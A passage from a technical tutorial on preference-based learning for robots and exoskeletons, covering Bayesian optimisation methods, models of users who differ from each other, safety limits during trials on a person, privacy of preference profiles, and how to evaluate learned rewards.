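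One common selection rule, also used in CRED's search for scenes, adds a multiple of the standard deviation to each setting's expected liking and picks the setting with the highest total. With a multiple of 1, the totals are 1.27 for 18 cm and 1.24 for 14 cm, so the wearer would try 18 cm next. Another rule, Thompson sampling, draws one complete curve of liking from the belief and picks the setting at its peak.

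Both rules concentrate on settings that the wearer might like most. A designer who wants to understand the wearer's preferences across the whole range can use information gain instead, but the wearer then has to spend more time walking with settings they dislike. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ROIAL, an exoskeleton method from 2021, as combining information gain with a Gaussian process.

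### CoSpar

*Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) applied this approach to Atalante, an exoskeleton with 12 motorised joints for people who have difficulty walking. Its algorithm, CoSpar, uses Thompson sampling to choose from a library of walking patterns, or gaits, that engineers have computed in advance.

A wearer can feel only one gait at a time, so they have to compare it with their memory of another. In CoSpar, the wearer can say whether they liked each trial more or less than the last one. Twenty trials then give 19 comparisons, whereas splitting them into separate pairs would give only 10. The wearer can also suggest a change, such as a longer step. The program records the suggested gait as preferred to the current one, but the designer can give this answer less weight because the wearer hasn't felt the suggested gait.

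In simulation, CoSpar tuned two settings for 100 random preference patterns, with 150 trials each. Suggestions always improved the results. Comparing trials in separate pairs gave the worst results, probably because it produced the fewest comparisons.

In one experiment, three people each tuned their step length over 20 trials and then ranked three gaits without knowing which was which. CoSpar found similar but distinct best step lengths for the three. Tucker and colleagues report that it consistently found gaits the users preferred. This shows that the method can work on people, but three participants and one setting are too few to show how often it would.

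### From two settings to six

CoSpar keeps an estimate for every combination of settings and a covariance for every pair of combinations. Six settings with 20 values each would give 64 million combinations. In tests of computing time, CoSpar became inconveniently slow with four settings and unusable with five or more.

Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, solved this problem with LineCoSpar, which searches one line at a time:

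1. Find the combination with the highest expected liking so far.
2. Draw a line through it in a random direction and mark evenly spaced points along the line.
3. Compute the belief only for those points and the combinations already in the data.
4. Draw one set of likings from that belief and let the wearer try the combination with the highest value.
5. Ask for a comparison with the previous trial and, if the wearer has one, a suggestion. Then return to step 1.

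With 20 points per line, the program considers at most 58 combinations on the 20th trial, however many settings there are. A random line usually changes all the settings together, so the method can exploit links between them, for example if a user who likes short steps also likes quick ones.

On a standard test function with three settings, LineCoSpar found good combinations faster than CoSpar. On random functions with six settings, it was trying good combinations after about 20 trials when the simulated user also gave suggestions. Six able-bodied people then used LineCoSpar to tune Atalante's step length, duration, width and height, and its pelvis roll and pitch.

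Tucker and colleagues chose comfort as the goal partly because the more common goal, reducing the energy a wearer burns, doesn't suit Atalante. The exoskeleton moves the wearer's legs, so walking takes little effort whether or not it is comfortable.

### Six settings in 20 comparisons

Liu and colleagues tuned a 3.8 kg hip exoskeleton that adds force to the wearer's own steps. Three points define how its torque, or turning force, changes over a step. Each point has a time and a strength, so there are six settings.

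In each comparison, the wearer walked with two torque profiles and chose one. The program selected each profile based on its expected liking plus a multiple of the standard deviation, using a smaller multiple for the second profile to keep it closer to known good settings. Both multiples were meant to shrink during the session, but with the published values, the quantity that sets them was still at 82% of its starting value after 20 comparisons, so the shrinking can have had only a small effect.

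The main improvement was how the program generated candidate settings. It fitted a bell curve to the settings tried so far, giving more weight to those the wearer seemed to like, and drew 90% of its candidates from that curve. The other 10% came from the whole range, in case the curve had centred on the wrong settings. CMA-ES-IG, described earlier, also moves a bell curve towards preferred behaviour.

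Five healthy people, all familiar with the device, completed 20 comparisons at each of three walking speeds. Sessions averaged about 21 minutes. The researchers then switched, without telling the wearers, to comparisons between the optimised profile and random ones. The wearers chose the optimised profile 90.7% of the time, and most often when the two profiles were very different.

The researchers also measured energy use in two or three of the participants.

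| Walking condition | Saving compared with no exoskeleton | Saving compared with the exoskeleton switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Treadmill, 0.6 m/s | 8.6% | 14.5% |
| Treadmill, 1.0 m/s | 9.3% | 14.6% |
| Treadmill, 1.4 m/s | 13.0% | 15.4% |
| Outdoors, 800 m | 4.5% | 8.6% |

The paper's abstract gives the treadmill figures from the last column. The middle column is more relevant to someone deciding whether to wear the device, because a switched-off exoskeleton is extra weight to carry.

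These savings also don't show that personal tuning was necessary, since any sensible torque profile might have produced some of them. A separate test of muscle activity gives better evidence. In two people, peak activity was 19.0% higher with random profiles than with the optimised ones at 0.6 m/s, and 22.8% higher at 1.0 m/s. The study didn't compare the optimised profiles with a standard one that an engineer had chosen for everyone, which would have been the most useful comparison.

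Liu and colleagues used 20 comparisons to tune six settings, which they contrast with the results of two earlier studies. Lee and colleagues' 2023 ankle study took 50 iterations to tune four settings, after training a model on other people's preferences. Arens and colleagues' 2025 study of a soft suit for lifting took 12 iterations to tune two settings, and used information about the smallest differences wearers can notice. Because the devices and stopping points differed, these counts don't show which method is most efficient. *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025) also studies this problem.

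### Searching close to a good starting point

Some controllers for walking robots have dozens of settings, which makes global search, which considers the whole range at every step, inefficient even if the computer can handle the calculations. Suppose every setting is scaled from 0 to 1, and a value is extreme if it is below 0.1 or above 0.9. With two settings, 36% of combinations include at least one extreme value. With six settings the share is 74%, and with 33 it is 99.9%. The program is also uncertain about almost all of these combinations, so a rule that favors uncertainty keeps selecting them.

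Menn, Kober and colleagues (2026), in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, instead search near the best combination found so far. They developed three methods:

- **TuRPBO** searches inside a box around the current best combination. The box grows after several new combinations in a row win their comparisons and shrinks after several in a row lose.
- **GIPBO** asks about nearby combinations to estimate the slope of the user's liking, then takes a step of fixed length uphill.
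- **PrefSQP** also estimates how the slope changes, which indicates how far away the peak is. With one setting, a slope of 0.6 that falls by 2 for each unit moved would put the peak 0.3 units away. The method then searches along the line towards the estimated peak.

GIPBO and PrefSQP use as many comparisons as there are settings before each step. With 30 settings, the user would have to answer 30 questions before the program moved to a new centre.

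The researchers compared these local methods with global ones on artificial functions with up to 96 settings. Local search helped most when there were many settings and small changes mattered. PrefSQP did particularly well on these problems, while TuRPBO was the most reliable overall. Global methods remained competitive when there were few settings or when preference changed slowly across the range. The local methods could get stuck at a local optimum if the starting point was poor.

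Computing time also differed. On a function with 32 settings, TuRPBO and PrefSQP each took about nine minutes in total, while GIPBO took more than four hours. A version of GIPBO that picks nearby combinations at random took 12 seconds.

In the final tests, the methods tuned controllers for a simulated one-legged hopper with 33 settings and a two-legged walker with 102. Each run began with five random trials per setting, and the search started from the best of them. TuRPBO found the best final controllers for both robots. The local methods also performed better over the whole search because they tried fewer bad controllers. One global method found good final controllers but tried many bad ones first, which could be expensive or dangerous on a real robot. Without the initial random trials, the purely local methods were less reliable.

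A program answered all the comparisons, and the walker needed 510 initial trials followed by 1,020 iterations, which is more than anyone could do in an exoskeleton. Menn and colleagues didn't test their methods against LineCoSpar, so their results don't show whether searching within a box or along a line would work better for the six settings of a walking pattern. A real device usually has a controller that already works reasonably well, which would give local search the good starting point it needs.

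### What is lost without a reward function

A reward function can score any trajectory whose features the program can compute, including one for a new task. Preferences for controller settings don't transfer so easily. If a wearer prefers a peak ankle torque of 14 newton metres on a treadmill, the program can't infer what they would prefer on stairs, and the same torque might feel different on another exoskeleton. Liu and colleagues had to repeat the optimisation at each walking speed. Outdoors, their controller estimated the wearer's speed and used the settings found for that speed.

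Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, reduce this repetition by adding the walking speed or the load to the Gaussian process as an input. The covariance between two trials is then

similarity of the settings × similarity of the conditions

In their simulations, conditions half the range apart have a similarity of 0.61, and conditions at opposite ends have a similarity of 0.14. If we apply the same values to walking speeds of 1.00, 1.25 and 1.50 metres per second, an answer at the middle speed affects the estimates for both other speeds, while an answer at the slowest speed has little effect on the estimates for the fastest. The program never asks the wearer to compare settings at different speeds.

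Nine healthy adults took part. Six tried 101 ankle profiles at each of the three speeds, and six tried 25 elbow profiles in each of five combinations of load and prior exercise; three people did both studies. For each person and condition, the researchers fitted a separate model to all of the answers and used it as the reference. They then checked how closely each method matched the reference after five trials per condition.

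| Correlation with the reference | Ankle | Elbow |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each condition | 0.644 | 0.476 |
| One model that ignores the condition | 0.644 | 0.392 |
| Model that shares answers between similar conditions | 0.720 | 0.526 |

Separate models would have needed about eight trials per condition for the ankle and six for the elbow to match the shared model's results with five. The advantage shrank as people gave more answers, and after 20 elbow trials the shared model matched the reference slightly less well than separate models did. The reference was itself an estimate, so Baek and colleagues also tested predictions of answers that weren't used to fit the models. The shared model beat separate models in both studies, but its elbow predictions were still poor, giving the actual answer a typical probability of 0.37, compared with 0.33 for guessing evenly between "better",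 "worse" and "equal".

Sharing can also make the model less accurate. In simulations where preferences in different conditions were unrelated, it lowered the average correlation with the true preferences by 0.12 compared with separate models. A designer should therefore collect a few answers in each new condition before relying on answers from other conditions. The study analysed recorded answers, so it doesn't show whether the shared model would choose better settings during a live session.

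Even when sharing works, it needs a measurable quantity, such as speed, to connect the conditions. Stairs and flat ground aren't two points on a scale like that. Tucker and colleagues looked for more general reasons for their six participants' choices by calculating measures of balance for the preferred gaits. Most people's choices fitted a measure of stability in motion, while one person's fitted measures of stability when standing still. If more data confirmed this pattern, designers could use these measures as features in a reward function and apply it to gaits or devices that the person hadn't tried.

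### Safety when every trial is on a body

Exoskeleton wearers have to feel a bad setting before they can reject it, unlike people watching a simulated arm, who can reject a bad trajectory without being harmed by it. The studies therefore limited the settings the program could try. Liu and colleagues set a safe range for every setting in advance and replaced any proposed value outside it with the nearest limit. They also gave participants a five-minute break for every 15 minutes of walking and kept each day's session under two hours.

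Limiting each setting separately doesn't rule out unsafe combinations. A long step may be safe when it is slow, and a quick step when it is short, but a step that is both long and quick may not be. Atalante's gait library offers better protection because engineers compute each gait as a whole and can check it for stability before anyone uses it. The search method also affects how much the settings change between trials. LineCoSpar's lines can cross much of the range, so the next trial may feel very different from the last. TuRPBO's box limits the size of the change, but it starts wide, so a designer would need to shrink it for use on a person.

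The model's belief about what a user likes can't replace these limits, because comparisons can't show that both settings are painful. Baek and colleagues collected ratings, which can show this, by asking ankle exoskeleton participants whether each profile was unacceptable, ambiguous or acceptable for continued walking. Their model then converted the ratings into comparisons, which discarded the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable. A safer system would keep that boundary and avoid settings that have a substantial chance of crossing it.

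Bad trials may also distort later answers. Baek and colleagues suspect that strong ankle torque at the wrong moment made some participants less willing to accept strong torque at any moment. The usual model assumes each answer is independent of earlier trials, so it would treat this reaction as a lasting preference. Starting near the current settings and increasing torque gradually would reduce the risk, but the program would take longer to find a good setting far from the starting point.

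The participants in the Liu, Baek and LineCoSpar studies were able-bodied, but many intended users are not. Some people with paralysis have reduced feeling in their legs and might not notice pressure or strain. For them, engineers would need to measure forces on the body and stop a trial when those forces got too high, even if the wearer reported being comfortable.

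## Using other people's preferences to learn a new user's

Most of the methods described so far learn each user's preferences from scratch. A company that has sold a hundred robots may have thousands of answers from earlier users, which could spare the next user many questions. How much those answers help depends on how the program combines them.

### Why one shared reward can suit nobody

Suppose a robot arm can put a mug down to the left of a keyboard, to the right of it, or in the middle, just in front of the keys. Half the users are left-handed and half are right-handed, with these rewards:

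| Place | Left-handed user | Right-handed user |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 3 | −3 |
| Middle | 1 | 1 |
| Right | −3 | 3 |

With β = 1, a left-handed user chooses the left over the middle 88% of the time, while a right-handed user chooses the middle over the left 98% of the time. If the program pools equal numbers of answers from both groups, the middle beats each side in 55% of comparisons, and the two sides tie. A single Bradley-Terry reward fits these results perfectly by giving the middle 0.20 more than either side. The arm then puts every mug in front of the keys, although every user would prefer it on their own side. More answers only narrow the posterior around this reward.

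If 80% of users are left-handed, the pooled reward favours the left, and right-handed users get the place they like least. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which users wanted a robot to reach different places in a maze. An ordinary reward model averaged their preferences, and the robot went to the wrong place for all of them. When one group was larger, the model learned that group's preferences and ignored the others. Zhou and Biyik suspected the same problem in their crowd-sourced answers.

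### A prior from the population

The simplest way to use earlier answers without pooling them is to estimate each earlier user's weights separately, fit a normal distribution to the estimates, and use that distribution as the new user's prior. The new user's answers then update this prior as usual.

For example, suppose earlier users' estimated weights on clearance average 0.5, with a variance of 0.05. Part of that variance comes from errors in the estimates. If the errors have a variance of 0.01, the users themselves differ with a variance of only 0.04, and the prior should use the smaller figure. If the new user's answers are also roughly bell-shaped evidence about the weight, then

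new mean = (0.5 / 0.04 + x / v) / (1 / 0.04 + 1 / v)

where x is the weight that the new user's answers suggest on their own and v is the variance of that estimate. If the first few answers suggest 0.9 with a variance of 0.04, the program settles on 0.70. Once further answers have reduced the variance to 0.005, it settles on 0.86. The population therefore has a strong influence at first and very little later on.

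This works well when people vary around a common norm. It works less well for the mugs, where a bell curve fitted to both groups would give the highest probability to preferences between the two, which no user has.

### A few types of user

A mixture model describes such a population better. In it, each user belongs to one of a few types, and each type has its own reward weights and share of the population. These shares are the prior for a new user's type. If 80% of earlier users were left-handed and a new user chooses the middle over the left, the probability that they are right-handed rises from 20% to 67%. If they then choose the right over the left, it rises to 99.9%. Two answers are enough here because the program already has each type's reward weights.

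*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) presents a Bayesian method for learning the types themselves. In its example, a Fetch robot must put a banana on one of three shelves. The fruit shelf is full, so adding the banana may knock other fruit off, while the two shelves with space usually hold cooked meals and toys. People reasonably disagree about which shelf is best.

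The program doesn't know who gave each ranking, so it adds up the probabilities for all the types:

P(ranking) = α₁ × P(ranking | w₁) + α₂ × P(ranking | w₂) + …

Here α₁ is the first type's share, w₁ is its list of weights, and each P(ranking | w) comes from the Plackett-Luce model. The posterior is a joint distribution over all the weights and shares. It always has several peaks, because swapping the labels of two types changes no prediction. Myers and colleagues therefore run many short Metropolis-Hastings chains and keep only the last sample from each, which covered the peaks more evenly than one long chain.

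They use rankings because anonymous pairwise answers may not reveal that there are different types of user. In the original mug example, the pooled answers look exactly like those of a single type of user who slightly prefers the middle. Rankings of all three places would distinguish the two cases, because the middle would come second in 86% of rankings with two types but in only 34% with the single type.

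Myers and colleagues build on a theorem by Zhao and colleagues, which guarantees that rankings of K trajectories can identify up to ⌊(K − 2) / 2⌋! types, given unlimited answers. The brackets mean rounding down, and the exclamation mark means the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to that number. The guarantee covers two types with rankings of six trajectories, and five types with rankings of eight. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so shorter rankings can still work. In a simulation with five types, Myers and colleagues used rankings of only six trajectories, and their method still did much better than the alternatives.

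Knowing which answers came from the same person also helps. In the mug example, the chance that one person prefers the left to the middle and the middle to the right is 43% with two types and 25% with the single type. A robot with user accounts can therefore learn types from ordinary comparisons.

### How well the mixture model worked

In a simulated spacecraft landing task, Myers and colleagues generated 100 pairs of users and asked each pair for 15 rankings. The two-type model's error fell with more rankings, while the single-reward model's error barely improved. The program also chose its questions by information gain about all the weights and shares. In this task, choosing questions this way took about 35% less data than asking random ones to predict rankings equally well.

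Choosing questions gave similar results in the user studies. Twenty-four people read an on-screen instruction, either to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible, and then ranked spacecraft trajectories. Choosing the questions again reduced the data needed by about 35%. The reduction was about 10% when another 26 people worked in pairs and ranked videos of the Fetch robot by their own preferences.

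The evidence that real people needed two rewards is weaker. The researchers compared the mixture with a single reward on the random questions from both studies, scoring each by the average log probability it gave to people's actual rankings. Higher scores are better, and random guessing among the 720 possible orders would score −6.58.

| Task | Single reward | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft, assigned goals | −8.23 | −5.91 |
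| Banana, people's own preferences | −5.21 | −4.70 |

The difference was significant only for the spacecraft, where the researchers had created the disagreement by assigning the goals. The single reward was also crude, since it just added up the features of each top-ranked trajectory.

The designer has to choose the number of types in advance. In a simulation with five true types, assuming three or seven types gave similar results to assuming five, and only assuming a single type gave significantly worse results. Choosing slightly too many therefore seems safer than choosing one. These experiments measured how well the program learned the types, not how quickly it recognised a new user's type or how well the robot then served that user.

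### A continuous hidden variable

Some differences between people don't fall into groups. Poddar and colleagues instead describe each user with a short list of numbers, z, which can take any value. Their method, variational preference learning (VPL), has two main parts:

- The encoder is a neural network that takes a user's answered comparisons and outputs a bell curve over z.
- The reward network takes a situation and a value of z and outputs a reward, so it can give the same situation different rewards for different users.

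With a particular z, the chance of an answer follows the Bradley-Terry model. Exact Bayesian inference is again too slow, so the program trains both networks to maximise

average of log P(answers | z) − KL(q(z | answers) ‖ p(z))

where q is the encoder's bell curve, p is the prior over z, and the average is over values drawn from q. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second is the KL divergence from the prior, which penalises the encoder for drawing strong conclusions about a user from weak evidence. The whole expression is never greater than the log probability of the answers, so researchers call it the evidence lower bound.

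Suppose z is a single number with a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Moving the bell curve to a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.82. If this raises the typical probability of each answer from 0.5 to 0.9, each answer adds 0.59, so at least two answers are needed to outweigh the penalty.

VPL therefore keeps an approximate posterior over z. It uses single best estimates for the parameters of the two networks, so the posterior leaves out uncertainty about what the networks learned from earlier users. PreferenceEKF also tracks a short list of numbers that adjusts a reward network, but its numbers come from one training run, while in VPL differences between earlier users determine what the numbers mean.

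### Training and testing VPL on robot tasks

Comparisons don't determine the scale of a reward, so the learned rewards could be ten times larger for one value of z than for another. This made it hard to train one policy for everyone. Poddar and colleagues replaced the reward for each situation with the average probability, always between 0 and 1, that the user would prefer that situation to others in the data. They then trained a single policy that takes z as an input. For a new user, the program infers z from a few answers and runs the policy with that value, without further training.

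The researchers tested VPL in simulation. Robots had to go to a preferred place in a maze, put a box in one of two places on a table, take a bowl to one of five places in a home, and tidy objects by function or by material. VPL succeeded more often than an ordinary reward model and than methods that learned how much users disagreed without identifying each user's preference. In the maze, it did about as well as a method that was given the user's goal.

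To choose comparisons for a new user, the program considers many sets of comparisons from the data and picks the set with the highest information gain about z. This method matched the performance of random selection with half as many comparisons. A comparison that most users answer the same way has little value because the answer hardly helps to identify the user.

In tests with language models, VPL still predicted preferences better than the other methods when 25% of a user's earlier answers were wrong. At 50%, the answers contained no information and VPL did no better than an ordinary reward model. Poddar and colleagues simulated their users because no large dataset of preferences from people who truly disagreed was available.

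### Reducing many users to a few policies

A policy that adapts to every value of z is hard to check, because nobody can test all of its behaviours. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, argue that this matters for devices such as medical exoskeletons, which in the United States need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. Their method, PREC (Preference-based Reward Clustering), returns to a small number of user types. The company chooses the number of types, K, based on how many policies it has the resources to check.

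PREC uses labels instead of comparisons. Each user watches short pieces of robot behaviour and marks each one good or bad. The method works as follows:

1. Combine the recorded behaviour from all users, ignoring the labels, and train a shared network to predict how each action changes the robot's state.
2. Freeze that network and add K small reward networks on top of it, one for each type.
3. Calculate how well each type's reward explains each user's labels, and assign the user to the most probable type.
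4. Retrain each type's reward, mainly on the labels of the users assigned to it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, then train one policy for each type from the recorded behaviour.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. If ρₖ is the prior probability of type k and Lᵢₖ is the probability it gives to all of user i's labels, then

P(user i is type k) = ρₖ Lᵢₖ / (ρ₁ Lᵢ₁ + ρ₂ Lᵢ₂ + …)

Suppose two types have equal priors, and one type's reward gives each of a user's ten labels a probability of 0.7 while the other's gives each 0.6. The user then has an 82% probability of belonging to the first type. PREC assigns the user entirely to that type and ignores the 18% probability of the second. It computes a posterior over each user's type but doesn't act on the uncertainty, and it keeps no posterior over the rewards.

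The reward learned for a type with very few users could overfit their labels. Kim and colleagues therefore let every user influence every type's reward, with a weight of 1 for their own type and 0.05 for the others. With 30 users and 50 labels each, outsiders contribute about 5% of the total weight for a type with 15 users and 31% for a type with three. This makes small groups' rewards more stable but pulls them towards other users' preferences. The researchers prove that the repeated steps never make their training objective worse, but not that the resulting groups are the right ones.

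### What PREC achieved

Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking and running robots with 30 simulated users. Each user's preferences combined three features, such as steady posture, regular gait and energy efficiency. They first checked whether PREC grouped together users with similar true preferences. The table gives the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when users are much more similar to their own group than to the nearest other group, and negative when many are in the wrong group.

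| Method | 2 groups | 3 groups | 5 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREC | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Fit each user's weights on the true features, then group | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Train a network for each user, then group | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Random groups | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.22 |

PREC did better than a method that already had the true features, especially with five groups. This is probably because the other methods estimate each user's preferences separately before grouping the users, and 50 labels per user give poor estimates. PREC instead uses the labels of similar users while it forms the groups.

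The researchers then calculated all users' average satisfaction with the resulting policies, the average among the least satisfied 30%, and the geometric mean, which falls sharply if anyone is very dissatisfied. With accurate labels, PREC with three or five types consistently outperformed a pooled reward, separate rewards for each user, and an adapted version of VPL on all three measures. This pattern largely held when errors changed 16% or 28% of the labels.

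The comparison with VPL doesn't establish whether types are better than a continuous variable. Kim and colleagues had to adapt VPL to good-or-bad labels and changed its encoder, and 30 users is a small population from which to learn what z should represent.

Both main parts of PREC, the shared network and the influence of outsiders, helped on average. The paper claims that removing both gave the weakest version, but on the half-cheetah and the hopper, removing only the shared network was worse. The influence of outsiders may therefore do harm when the underlying network is poor.

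PREC's advantage over separate rewards also depended on the number of labels. On the hopper, it did much better with 10 to 50 labels per user, but with 500, separate rewards gave the highest average and geometric mean satisfaction. For the least satisfied users, the pooled reward did surprisingly well with few labels but much worse with more. A company might therefore start new users on a shared type and switch them to a personal reward after they have given hundreds of answers, if it can check a separate policy for each of them.

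All 30 users took part in training, so the study doesn't show how well PREC would serve someone new. The formula in step 3 could match a new user to a type after they had labelled a few pieces of behaviour. The researchers leave tests with real people and physical robots to future work.

### Users unlike anyone before them

The formula can give one type a high probability even when no type fits the user. In the example with ten labels, the first type gave each label a probability of 0.7 and the second gave 0.6. If those probabilities had been 0.35 and 0.30, both types would have predicted the user's labels worse than a coin toss, but the formula would still return 82% for the first type because only the ratio matters.

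A designer can guard against this by adding an "other" type that gives every label a probability of 0.5. With a prior of 5%, this type would have a posterior probability of 0.3% for the user who fits reasonably well and 75% for the one who fits neither type. The program could then return to a broad prior to learn the second user's preferences.

A population prior causes a milder form of the same problem. It allows unusual preferences, but a user who has them must give more answers to overcome the prior. VPL's reward network has also learned to respond only to the differences between users in its training data. If no earlier user cared about noise, there may be no value of z that represents a user who does.

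An assistive robot's prior could assign high probability to the wrong preferences for someone with paralysis if it was built from the answers of able-bodied adults, the participants in most of the exoskeleton studies.

### A study with people who have paralysis

In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) worked with ten adults with partial or complete paralysis from conditions such as stroke or spinal cord injury. Participants watched videos of a mobile robot fetching objects in a kitchen. They then used three methods, in random order, to describe how fast the robot should move, how close it should come and how often it should tell them what it was doing.

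| Method | Average time | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | All |
| Spoken or written comments | 6 min 16 s | All |
| Pairwise comparisons | 30 min limit | About 41 of 153 |

People found commenting less demanding than comparisons on every part of the workload scale. It was also less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire, although it took two minutes longer. Average effort and frustration were slightly higher than with the questionnaire, mainly because of one participant who was already exhausted from the comparisons.

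The comparisons in this study covered every possible pair, which no method in the earlier sections requires. At the participants' pace of about 44 seconds per comparison, 20 well-chosen comparisons would take around 15 minutes, which is much more manageable but still more than twice as long as commenting.

In this method, a language model relates each person's comments and medical background to a standard framework from occupational therapy, then writes what the paper calls "beliefs". These are rules, such as keeping a medium distance by default and a larger one when approaching the user's side. The model then turns the rules into decision trees that the robot can follow. It does this ten times, and another language model selects the version with the fewest structural errors. The method keeps no posterior and doesn't estimate how likely a rule is to be right, so the program has no basis for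 asking a follow-up question about a vague comment.

Shankar and colleagues found that all 42 rules carried over correctly into the decision trees. Participants generally agreed that the settings suited them, and three occupational therapists judged the robot's behaviour safe. But participants didn't compare this behaviour with behaviour based on the questionnaire or the comparisons, so the study shows that commenting is easier than answering 41 comparisons but doesn't show that it leads to a better robot. The framework and the language model also supply general knowledge about people with disabilities. This can fill gaps in a short comment, but like any population prior, it can be wrong about an individual.

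### Asking for a style in words

Other recent systems also skip comparisons and let users say how they want a task done. In *TacStyle*, Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues (2026) look at preferences that are hard to put into exact words, such as wiping a table "a bit more firmly".

Their program first learns to summarise each recorded trajectory with a low-dimensional style value, also written z. This z describes the robot's behaviour instead of the user. During training, the program penalises

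(|z₁ − z₂| − β × d)²

for each pair of trajectories, where d is the average difference between their states and β is here just a learned scale. Equal steps in z should therefore produce roughly equal changes in behaviour. The designer labels only the two extremes, such as "gentle" and "firm", and a language model picks a value between them from the user's request. If gentle is 0, firm is 1 and the current value is 0.4, it might respond to "a bit more firmly" with 0.5.

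Robledo and colleagues used 30 demonstrations at five heights for a simulated arm that wiped a table, and 15 demonstrations at three levels of tightness for a real arm that helped a person fold a T-shirt. They report that TacStyle matched the requested styles more precisely than a policy that took language directly, even though TacStyle used far fewer labels.

TacStyle passes a single value of z to the policy, with no distribution around it. If "a bit" means 0.05 to one person and 0.2 to another, the user has to correct the robot with further requests. A Bayesian version could keep a distribution over the user's preferred z and update it after each request or comparison. Because it would have only one number to learn, it would probably need very few answers.

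*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents 312 simulated tasks for measuring how well robots follow users' preferences. The tasks cover 37 preferences of three kinds. Some concern the robot's motion, such as avoiding part of a table, and others a skill, such as placing a mug with its handle facing outwards. The rest follow from a description of the user. For example, if the user likes to protect table surfaces, the robot should put the mug on a coaster. Fifteen people rated the realism of the preferences at an average of 8.35 out of 10.

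The benchmark scores preference satisfaction separately from task success, at 0, ¼, ¾ or 1. A robot that puts the mug on the table with the handle facing the wrong way completes the task but fails the preference. Li and colleagues found that current large robot policies were poor at following preferences they hadn't trained on. Fine-tuning on demonstrations helped, but the policies still had trouble applying preferences to new tasks, combining two preferences, and handling conflicts. Mixing in demonstrations without preferences preserved ordinary task performance better than training on the two kinds in sequence, but the policies could then learn motion preferences less well.

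Every preference in the benchmark is given as a written instruction. Li and colleagues exclude preferences that a robot would have to infer from past interactions, so a high score shows that a policy can carry out a known preference but doesn't show that it can discover one. A robot could learn from comparisons that a user wants the handle facing outwards, and a policy that does well on this benchmark could then act on that preference.

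### Preferences that change

The usual posterior treats all of a user's answers as evidence about fixed weights. After two years of answers, it may be so narrow that, if an injury or a new home changed the user's preferences, the robot would need many more answers to learn the new ones.

*PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) infers what help a person wants when they make a vague request. It observes which tasks the person does alone and which they ask the robot to do, and estimates how much walking, lifting or remembering each task requires. A classifier then predicts which tasks they would rather hand over. The system retrains the classifier before each new request, using only data from the most recent days, so it can adapt if the person's physical condition changes. However, this also discards old evidence about preferences that haven't changed.

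A Bayesian program can discount old answers more gradually by widening its belief over time, much as PreferenceEKF does after each answer. If the belief about a weight has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the program adds 0.001 to the variance every day, the standard deviation reaches 0.2 after 30 days without answers. The old average remains the best guess, but new answers change it more. A designer could set a different rate for each weight, since a preferred walking speed may change faster than a preference about fragile objects.

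Some apparent changes in preference are temporary. Myers and colleagues describe a usually timid driver who drives aggressively when in a hurry. If the program treats this as a lasting change, it will be wrong again the next day. A mixture model can instead give one person several types and learn which applies in each situation. Other changes are predictable. The therapists in the paralysis study said the robot should probably announce its actions less often as the user gets used to it. That system can do this only when asked.

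### What a preference profile stores

Following a user over time means storing information about them. PARAssist keeps camera images, locations and transcripts of the user's conversations with other people, who may not have agreed to be recorded. The system for people with paralysis uses their diagnosis and details of their abilities. VPL needs much less information, because Poddar and colleagues designed it to work from a few answers without personal details.

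The learned summary can be even smaller. Once a robot has matched a user to one of PREC's types, it needs only that type's number to choose a policy, and with VPL it needs only z. The company could then delete the user's answers, but it could no longer use them to retrain the model or correct a wrong match. Even a short profile can be sensitive, because a preference for slow movement and help with lifting may reveal an impairment that the user never mentioned.

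## Checking the result and recognising failure

A robot can act on a wrong belief about its user for months if nobody checks it. Checks range from predicting a few of the user's answers, which takes almost no effort, to watching how people live with the new behaviour, but a robot can pass any one of them and still be wrong.

### Predicting answers and stating the right confidence

The easiest check is to keep some of the user's answers out of training and see whether the program predicts them. Researchers usually report the share it gets right, which ignores how confident it was. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) defines both this kind of score and log loss, which penalises confident mistakes. Suppose two programs each predict eight out of ten answers correctly, one always with 60% confidence and the other always with 99%. Their log losses are 0.59 and 0.93.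 Guessing with 50% confidence would score 0.69, so the overconfident program does worse than guessing.

The test comparisons should be chosen at random, because a program that chooses its own questions often picks ones whose answers it can't predict. One person's answers also give only a rough estimate of its accuracy. If the program predicts 15 out of 20 correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%. Even a perfect model shouldn't be expected to score 100%, because it can't predict a user's slips.

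A more serious problem is that the test comparisons usually show the same kinds of behaviour as the training data. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested rewards on 1,770 held-out comparisons between trajectories. The rewards predicted 93% to 98% of the answers correctly, yet robots trained on them mostly failed at their tasks. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) explains that, in general, optimising a policy takes the robot into new situations, where it can exploit errors in the reward. A better test set therefore includes comparisons between the old behaviour and the behaviour that the new reward produces.

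Measuring calibration takes more answers than one user is likely to give. Researchers therefore pool answers from many users, but this can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a program assigns 80% confidence to every prediction, and its predictions are right 95% of the time for consistent users and 65% of the time for inconsistent ones. With equal numbers of answers from each group, it looks perfectly calibrated even though it is underconfident for consistent users and overconfident for inconsistent ones.

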